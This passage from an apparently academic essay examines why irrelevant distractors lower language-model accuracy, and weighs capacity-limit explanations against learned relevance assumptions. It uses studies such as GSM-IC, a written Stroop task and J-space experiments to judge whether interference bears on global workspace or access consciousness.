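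Gupta and colleagues found that the kind of distractor mattered more than expected from a simple limit on quantity. When they made the extra problems more similar to the main one without changing their number, accuracy fell on maths problems and analogies, where the similar problems introduced a competing operation or rule. Accuracy did not fall on chains of facts, where the names in the question identified the right chain.

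They also trained a small classifier to recognise, from a model's internal activity, whether a prompt presented a problem in an easy or a difficult way. They then tested it on each kind of difficulty after leaving that kind out of the training. The classifier could still recognise extra distractors and, to some extent, shuffled sentences, but it did little better than chance on similar distractors and second tasks. If all these difficulties used up one resource, we might expect them to leave a common trace. The poor results on the last two therefore weaken Wang and Sun's argument for a single resource, which relies on the similar shapes of their curves, although a classifier could miss a trace that exists.

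The case against one general capacity doesn't rule out every limit. Models still show signs of internal competition. In the Claude experiment, for example, a calculation and a concept seldom appeared in the J-space at the same token.

### The Stroop task in people and models

In the written Stroop task from *CogBattery*, a label states the colour and the model has to report it while ignoring a colour word. Average accuracy fell from .926 when the word and the label agreed to .555 when they conflicted. People's accuracy in the original task fell only from .976 to .925.

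Hou and colleagues also counted how often the distracting word was given as the answer. Models gave it on .376 of the conflicting trials, which accounts for about five in six of their errors on those trials. People gave it on .042. Researchers have not published such counts for word problems.

A capacity limit is unlikely to have caused these errors, because each trial involves only two colours and the same models could repeat nine digits most of the time. The errors look more like a failure to act on the instruction about which colour to report, and they resemble those of the 1998 Stroop simulation.

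The gap between models and people was much smaller for the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. Conflict increased their error rate by only .043 more than it did for people, and with so few models, the true difference could be zero. The gap might be smaller because larger models have more capacity, or because they have learned better which information to ignore when following an instruction.

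The human comparison is only approximate, because no people took the written version. People have more practice at reading words than at naming colours, an imbalance that a model does not have to overcome when it receives both colours as text. Models that see images may not have this imbalance either. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that conflicting words and images lowered accuracy in every model it tested, but in its Stroop tasks, 37 of 43 models were about equally good at reporting the word and the colour.

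### When more reasoning means more distraction

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models extremely easy questions whose answer was always 2. A prompt might begin by saying that you have an apple and an orange, and end by asking how many fruits you have. In between, the researchers put one to five distractors, either statements with numbers, such as probabilities, or pieces of Python code.

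They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In one, they told the model how much to reason. In the other, they let the model decide how much to reason, collected five answers to each question, and ranked the answers from shortest to longest reasoning.

Longer reasoning made some models less accurate on questions with distractors, but the effect is far from universal. With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but only about 85 to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. When the researchers left its reasoning length unconstrained, DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% to 30% as it reasoned longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed less. With Python code as the distractor, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% and DeepSeek R1's changed little, while o3's improved with more reasoning when the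 researchers set the length. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on GSM-IC.

When a model chooses how long to reason, it is hard to tell whether longer reasoning causes errors, because a model may write more when it is already confused. This may explain why DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped sharply when it chose the length but not when the researchers set it. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both cases, so the extra reasoning probably caused some of its drop.

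A simple capacity account does not predict this. The model had only two pieces of fruit to keep track of, and it could already answer correctly without reasoning, even with the distractors present. On that account, writing out its reasoning should only have made the task easier.

Gema and colleagues report that the models' written reasoning first focused on the irrelevant details, then turned to the simple answer, and then returned to the details. They describe the models as trying to use all the information in the prompt. We would expect this if the models assumed that everything in a question matters, because more reasoning would give them more opportunities to find a use for the distractor.

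Defenders of a capacity limit could reply that written reasoning also gives the model more to process. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models repeat distracting text in their reasoning and return to it several times, so each distractor makes up more of the text that later steps have to read. Distracting images lowered accuracy without making the reasoning longer. Writing would then help when a model records results it needs and hurt when it records distractors. This account is plausible, but it no longer predicts that written reasoning will reduce interference.

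Another result from Gema and colleagues is harder to reconcile with any limit on quantity. They wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One mentioned a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the Birthday Paradox and tried to solve it instead of answering "1". When the researchers set the reasoning length, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3. They suggest that the extra text made the famous puzzle less recognisable. Distractors could easily help a model that has misunderstood what kind of question it is answering, but they should not help one that is already at capacity.

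### Why a reader expects every fact to matter

People also expect what they read to be relevant. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on cooperation, which he described in a set of maxims that include being relevant and giving no more information than the purpose requires. Listeners assume that speakers follow these maxims, so when a remark seems beside the point, they look for a reason it was made. If someone mentions that Lena's brother owns 9 pens and then asks about Lena's pencils, a listener may reasonably wonder whether she can use his pens too.

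Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024), in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, apply this kind of reasoning to mathematics. They point out that people write mathematics for other people, so how a writer presents a problem carries information beyond the calculation. They say superfluous information, among other cues, can legitimately affect how a reader interprets an expression, and suggest that some apparent weaknesses of models may be sensitivity to such cues.

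Their own evidence concerns the order in which equations are written. GPT-4o turned equations into word problems and then tried to recover the equations from the problems. It recovered the original equation 52% of the time and the same equation with its sides reversed only 0.2% of the time, although the two are mathematically equivalent. Models therefore pick up on choices that don't affect the calculation. The experiment did not include distractors, so it only indirectly supports the idea that models interpret distractors as hints.

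School word problems have stricter conventions than conversation. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how pupils solve them. Ideally, a pupil first pictures the situation and then decides what to calculate. Many pupils skip the first step and go straight from the numbers and keywords to a calculation. This usually works because applying a few obvious operations to the given numbers solves a standard problem.

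The best-known example of this kind of error involves missing rather than irrelevant information. Children are told that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain is. In a French study from 1980, 78% of first- and second-graders answered with a number, for example by adding 26 and 10. Limited capacity is a poor explanation, since the problem contains only two numbers. The children may have known that the answer made no sense. Researchers think they were following what they took to be the rules of the classroom, that every problem has an answer and that the numbers are there to be used.

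A language model could learn the same rules from its training data. Strohmaier and colleagues found that standard problems dominate the collections used to test models. GSM8K alone appeared in 146 of the 213 studies they reviewed. They also cite a 2021 finding that AI models could solve 60 to 80% of the problems in two older collections with the question removed. In those problems, a model could usually work out what to calculate from the numbers and the story.

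Strohmaier and colleagues also tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, on 287 word problems. The newest solved standard problems almost perfectly, but models still had difficulty when the situation was unrealistic or made no sense, as we would expect if they had learned a convention. But these scores are not enough to support the researchers' broader conclusion that models do not make sense of word problems at all. Similarly, the French children's answers did not show that they could not understand what a captain was.

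### Are the irrelevant clauses really irrelevant?

If a clause can reasonably be read as part of the problem, a model that uses it has not necessarily been distracted. Test writers can easily produce such clauses by accident. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo add irrelevant facts to GSM8K problems and then check its own work. In one problem, Betty is saving for a wallet, and it added that her grandparents later gave her another 2 dollars. The checking step rejected this addition because it lowers the amount she still needs from 5 dollars to 3.

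The checks also reject ambiguous pronouns and phrases that reveal that a fact is irrelevant. In one accepted problem, Albert buys large and small pizzas, and the extra fact is that a medium pizza has 12 slices. This fact is on topic but has no sensible use in counting the slices Albert ate.

However, a language model is not very reliable at checking its own distractors. In one published example, the checker flags a three-digit serial number that does not appear in the problem. Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 62% on the original problems to 40.2% on the new ones, a larger drop than on two earlier sets. The researchers take this as a sign that their distractors are better, but the drop would also be larger if more of the clauses changed the correct answer.

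The same doubt applies to GSM-NoOp, the set with the small kiwis. In the 2026 test with similar clauses, models lost almost no accuracy on the clauses that GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant. A clearly irrelevant clause still adds words and usually numbers, so a limit on quantity does not obviously explain why it does so much less harm. A learned assumption of relevance would explain this, provided that a model drops the assumption when a fact plainly has no use.

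Human scores on the same problems would show whether a clause is misleading in itself. A search found none for GSM-IC or the Apple problems. *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel, 2024) has the closest comparison. It tested GPT-4 and Ukrainian students aged 13 to 18, who had experience of mathematics competitions, on 25 counting problems in five versions each. One problem is to count the ways three girls can divide nine pearls. The version with irrelevant information adds that the girls are professional divers who can hold their breath for 8 to 10 minutes.

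Irrelevant information lowered GPT-4's accuracy from .82 to .77 and the students' from .78 to .64. Nikolaiev and colleagues say changes to the wording did not affect people, because no difference between versions was statistically significant for the students. But the students' drop was larger than GPT-4's, and the study was too small to rule out a real effect. It also used only the five best students from each group of seven, which may make people look less distractible than they are.

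A longer story produced the opposite result. A knight can take any of 3 roads to Ponyville, where he chooses one of 7 horses, and then any of 5 roads to Saddleford. The question is how many ways there are to travel. GPT-4 multiplied all three numbers to get 105, and all five of its attempts were marked wrong. All five students treated the horses as a story detail and gave the expected answer, 15. The wording was therefore not hopelessly ambiguous to people, although one could argue that riding a different horse is a different way to travel.

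### Findings that fit both explanations

Both explanations can account for why on-topic distractors do more harm. Children's errors are similarly hard to interpret. *A Joint Probabilistic Classification Model of Relevant and Irrelevant Sentences* (2014) cites research showing that pupils with mathematical learning disabilities find word problems especially difficult when they contain irrelevant information. These pupils might be able to hold fewer facts in mind, or they might be worse at recognizing which ones they need.

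Removing the distractor before solving the problem does not show which explanation is right either. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), Llama 2 70B first extracted the relevant parts of GSM-IC problems and then solved the shortened versions. Accuracy rose by about 12% with random distractors and 10% with on-topic ones, while an instruction to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently help. The model could evidently recognise much of the irrelevant material when that was its only task. But both explanations can account for the gain, because the shorter problem takes up less capacity and also contains less irrelevant material to misinterpret.

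Training should be a better test, because it can change a learned assumption more easily than a fixed limit. On GSM-DC, training with distractors removed most of a small model's drop in performance, which favours a learned cause. On NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues got mixed results from training. A capacity limit could explain the remaining drop, but so could training that did not teach the model which passages to rely on.

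The two causes can also work together. If a model treats the brother's pens as relevant, tracking them will use up some of whatever capacity it has. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing the effect of one clause that seems relevant with that of ten plainly irrelevant ones, while keeping the calculation the same. The ten clauses should reduce accuracy more than the single one if the number of facts matters most, and less if apparent relevance does.

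## Does interference count for or against workspace-like access?

Distractor interference is, by itself, weak evidence about whether a language model has general access to its information. It doesn't rule out access, because distracted people also fail to use information available to them, and it doesn't show access, because irrelevant input can mislead very simple programs too. The argument against general availability has three premises: the model encodes the facts it needs, it fails to use at least one of them when a distractor is present, and it would use them if they were globally available. The third premise is the weakest, but the first two are also harder to combine than they seem.

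### Which fact goes unused?

There is good evidence that models encode the numbers in many word problems, at least when the distractor comes after them. But part of this evidence, the model's success without the distractor, also counts against the conclusion that the encoded numbers are unavailable. If a model answers 24 without the sentence about Lena's brother, the number of boxes can evidently reach the process that works out the answer. Missing availability in its strict form wrongly predicts that the model would fail with or without the distractor.

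Critics could argue more narrowly that the model may solve the standard problem with a practised routine, such as multiplying the two numbers it finds, and that nothing outside that routine can use the numbers. The distractor would then disrupt the routine, and the model would have no general access to fall back on. In that case, it would resemble Block's patients with a blind area.

This argument is better than the original, but it needs evidence that the model cannot use the number of boxes for anything else, such as saying how many boxes there are. A wrong total does not show this. For some kinds of fact, there is evidence against the claim. In Claude, replacing one country with another in the J-space changed the answers to several different questions, although the same method failed with small numbers.

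Intrusion errors are a problem for the second premise. A model that answers 33 has used every number it needed, so critics have to argue instead that the fact it failed to use is that the brother's pens are irrelevant. But then the first premise is unsupported, because nobody has shown that general-purpose models encode the fact that such a sentence is irrelevant. If a model never worked out that the pens were irrelevant, its mistake was not a failure to access information it contained.

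Omission errors such as 6 fit the argument better. So do errors in which the distractor replaces the needed item, which make up most of the models' mistakes on the written Stroop task. But without proper error counts for word problems, it is unclear how much of the interference the argument applies to.

### Distracted people

The third premise is that a model would use any information globally available to it. People are a counterexample. Dehaene and Naccache mention that people whose attention is elsewhere can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. Block describes experiments in which people hear a different programme in each ear through headphones. When they attend to one, they can report only superficial features of the other. They could have followed either one, so the ignored programme was available to them even though they made little use of it.

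The ignored programme also influenced how people interpreted ambiguous sentences in the programme they were following. Information that a person has not selected can therefore intrude on their task, and such intrusion does not show that they lack general access to what they hear.

These cases refute the general premise that failing to use information proves it was unavailable, because people can fail to use information that is available to them. The argument doesn't depend on models being like people, since a single counterexample from any system refutes a general rule.

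For the same reason, the comparison cannot show that models do have access. A short program that finds every number in a text and multiplies them together answers 24 to Lena's problem without the sentence about the brother, and 216 with it. The program shows distractor interference by the usual definition, but nobody would say that the number of boxes is available to it for reasoning in general.

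We think distracted people have access because we have other evidence for it. Someone who gets Lena's total wrong can usually still say how many boxes she bought, and can correct the total when a friend points out the mistake. Researchers need this kind of evidence to show that a model has access, because interference alone does not show it.

Critics could avoid the counterexample by taking "globally available" to mean "already broadcast", since the gorilla never entered the workspace. But a workspace theorist could then accept their conclusion. Their premise would also still be doubtful, because a system can broadcast a fact without acting on it correctly.

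Burge's example of the rainy night in Salisbury is close to a philosophical case of distraction. As Stoljar interprets it, the person's philosophical thoughts are not conscious because images of Salisbury have taken over their mind. Stoljar also imagines the reverse, in which the thoughts eventually crowd out the images. Yet Burge allows that the thoughts may be fully available for other rational activity the whole time. On this description, the competing images keep the thoughts from being conscious without making them unavailable.

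Whether absorption in the images also takes away access depends on the definition of access. If access requires only that a thought be poised for use, Burge's thinker may have access to the philosophical thoughts throughout. Stoljar's definition also requires attention, so the thinker loses access while absorbed in the images. Someone who applied Stoljar's definition to a language model could say that a distractor temporarily removed the model's access to a fact even though the fact remained available.

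The third premise is easier to defend in a weaker form, that systems *usually* use the relevant information available to them. Frequent failures on easy problems then make it less likely that the information was available, but how much less likely depends on how often people fail in similar conditions. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for the bias of judging other systems against an inflated idea of human ability. In one small comparison on counting problems, irrelevant information lowered students' scores more than GPT-4's, but in the Stroop comparison, models did much worse than people. These results do not support a general assumption that people would have ignored the distractor.

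### Access does not require a limit

A model that nothing could distract might still have access in Block's sense, because his definition doesn't limit how much information can be ready for use at once. A system that broadcast everything it encoded to all its processes, without any item interfering with another, would meet this definition very well. A complete lack of interference would therefore be evidence against a workspace of limited capacity, but not against access.

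Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish a mere collection of accessible representations from a unified stream of them. They think the Claude experiments strongly support the existence of a collection, but they are not yet convinced that there is a stream. Claiming a full global workspace is stronger still, because it also requires specialised modules that all receive the same information.

They list limited capacity and competition for entry as possible signs of a stream. Competition would therefore be evidence about how a model's accessible representations are organised, but a model could have many accessible representations that never compete. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues treat evidence of a global workspace as evidence of access consciousness, but a system without a workspace might have access by some other means.

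Models are becoming harder to distract. In the test from March 2026, they lost almost no accuracy when the added clauses were truly irrelevant. It is more reasonable to think that one extra sentence is too small a load to test a capacity limit than to conclude that models lost a workspace by learning to ignore irrelevant details. In that case, older models' failures with one extra sentence were not good evidence of such a limit. Treating those failures as a sign of a workspace would also seem to require treating the newer result as a sign against one.

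### How much should interference change an estimate?

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure the strength of this evidence. It uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(interference, if there is a workspace) / P(interference, if there is not)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, even evidence that looks striking hardly changes the odds. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities for language models, so the numbers that follow are only illustrative.

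Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a model has a workspace of limited capacity. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Suppose also that interference has a probability of 0.9 if the model has such a workspace and 0.8 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so observing interference raises the odds to 0.48 and the probability only slightly, to about 0.33.

The figure of 0.8 is high because softmax attention, shared representations or a learned assumption of relevance could each cause interference without a workspace.

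A more specific result could change the estimate much more. Suppose researchers gave a model two demanding tasks and found that each kept the other's contents out, and suppose this result was three times as likely with a workspace as without one. The odds would rise from 0.48 to 1.45, a probability of 0.59. Without the earlier evidence of interference, the same result would have raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.56. Nearly all of the increase from 0.30 to 0.59 therefore comes from the exclusion.

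Finding no interference would also be more informative than finding some. On the same assumptions, the probability of finding none is 0.1 with a workspace and 0.2 without one. That likelihood ratio of 0.5 lowers the estimated probability of a workspace from 0.30 to 0.18.

The table repeats the calculation for a sceptic and an enthusiast, with the same illustrative likelihoods.

| Starting probability | After finding no interference | After finding interference | After also finding exclusion |
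|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The ratio of three in favor of the workspace reading is on the high side for exclusion. In Claude, a calculation tended to keep a concept out of the J-space, but that could happen without a workspace if the calculation and the concept needed the same circuits. If exclusion were only one and a half times as likely with a workspace as without one, the estimate would rise from 0.33 to 0.42 instead of 0.59.

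Multiplying the two ratios also risks counting the same evidence twice. It is correct only if the second ratio takes the first finding into account. If a single feature of attention caused both the interference and the exclusion, someone who already knew about the interference should be less surprised by the exclusion, so the second ratio should be smaller.

Chandaria and colleagues use a much more elaborate Bayesian model to assess whether AI systems could be conscious, in the sense of having experiences. Their illustrative results for current language models range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending as much on which theories of consciousness a person finds plausible as on how that person interprets the evidence. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the method is to its assumptions and is not an empirical estimate. The same warning applies to the much simpler calculation here,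 but it is still useful for showing that evidence both sides expect can do little to settle their disagreement.

### Could anything refute the workspace reading?

A critic might object that workspace theorists can explain any result. They can say that the workspace was full when a distractor does harm, and that it had room to spare, or that the task was automatic and did not need it, when the distractor does no harm. Albantakis extends the complaint about unclear conditions to theories of consciousness in general, and cites a review that counted 22 neurobiological theories. The review found that theories seemed to be multiplying as evidence accumulated, when one would hope the evidence would rule some out.

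The objection is fair if the only evidence is a change in accuracy. But the stricter version of the theory also makes predictions about what happens inside a model, and some of these could be false. One test would use a capacity estimate that researchers fixed in advance. The word-list experiment suggested that Claude's J-space holds about six unrelated words at a time. Suppose a model still used every fact it needed for a task that depends on the J-space, even when it also had to keep 20 or 50 unrelated items active there. That would count heavily against a limit of about six.

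It would also count against a shared workspace if the number of boxes didn't affect the total, even though the same internal state let the model compare that number with another. Competition for the J-space would be a poor explanation of a mistake that persisted after researchers removed the distractor from the J-space, strengthened the needed fact, and confirmed that both changes had worked.

He and Wu have shown that claims about a workspace can fail a test. They trained two models that differed only in their training data. In one, a module combined the broadcast message with its own facts, as the theory requires. In the other, the module just passed on an answer that another module had worked out. Only transplanting messages distinguished the two models, which gave the same results when the researchers measured accuracy or switched off the broadcast.

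He and Wu's results also show why some negative findings are inconclusive. When they gave the modules a second way to communicate, switching off the workspace did little harm, but transplanting a message showed that the modules were still using it. A model may therefore normally use a workspace but manage without it when researchers remove it.

Defenders of the workspace reading can still try to explain away an unfavorable result by saying, for example, that the Jacobian lens missed some of the contents. This may be true, since Butlin, Shiller and colleagues expect the lens to miss concepts that do not match single tokens. But each such explanation should limit what else defenders can claim. A defender who says that one distractor did no harm because the workspace is large cannot also treat harm from one distractor in the same model as evidence that its workspace was full.

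The view that the information is not available can also be made impossible to refute. Every time an intervention restores a lost answer, supporters of this view could say that the intervention created a route to the information that the model did not have before.

The safest approach is to state predictions before doing the experiment. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, replicated the main J-space findings on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. He thinks the workspace hypothesis made useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into an analysis done after the results are known. Dehaene and Naccache proposed their test with two simultaneous tasks before they saw any results from it, so its outcome carries more weight than a later reinterpretation of old accuracy scores would.

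### Lack of ability, or a lapse?

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the difference with the clause "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked". English speakers know all the grammar they need to understand it, but they may struggle because their working memory is limited. This is a problem of performance, whereas people who speak only English fail to understand Mandarin because they lack the competence.

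Distraction could be a problem of performance rather than competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which doesn't assume that models have human-like knowledge. They argue that researchers too readily treat a model's failures as proof that it lacks an ability. A model that has the ability may still fail because the test makes an unrelated demand, because the model needs more computation before it answers, as a student may need pen and paper, or because mechanisms inside the network interfere with each other.

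They illustrate this last cause with small transformers that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Such a network can learn a method that works for every sum and still get new sums wrong, because answers it memorised earlier interfere with it. Its accuracy improves later in training, when the memorised answers disappear. Similarly, a model might have a sound method for working out Lena's total but get it wrong because it also has a habit of using every number in the text.

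This reasoning risks excusing any failure. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model to see whether an outside factor caused the failure, and asking whether the cause lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes. The answer depends on which ability is being tested. In the experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, a misleading clause seemed to corrupt the model's choice of operations before it inserted the numbers. The numbers still reached the calculation, so the clause is an outside factor in a test of whether the model could access them. But if the test is whether the model can decide what to calculate, the failure lies in the process being tested and cannot be excused this way.

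Firestone's remedy is to remove or allow for the suspected obstacle and test again. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity, so psychologists instead measured how long babies looked at puppet shows. The babies stared longer at objects that floated without support. Chimpanzees might likewise fail to learn spoken language because of the shape of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that Nim lacked the competence for language.

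The experiments that redirected a model's attention are tests of this kind, but they gave the models more help than the puppet shows gave the babies, because the researchers usually specified which text mattered. The recoveries are therefore good evidence that the models could use the information, but poor evidence that they could select it on their own. When a model doesn't recover, a real limitation becomes more likely, although the intervention may just have been too crude.

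The allowances should also be the same for people and machines. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that it may be reasonable to discount some errors that competing circuits cause in a model, since researchers often discount people's slips. If human slips reveal more about competence than linguists have assumed, researchers should count them too, under matched conditions. Matching conditions can change the result. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When a later study gave the models a few examples, they did at least as well as the people.

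Unequal preparation cannot explain all distractor interference, because solved examples and instructions to ignore irrelevant information often helped models only a little. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that passing or failing a single test does not settle whether a system has an ability. For example, a model that answers 24 without the distractor might still be using a narrow routine.

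A fair comparison would give people and models the same problems and preparation, then ask those who answered wrongly how many boxes Lena bought. A correct reply would show that the number was still available, but not that the person or model had accessed it while working out the total, because the new question draws attention back to the boxes.
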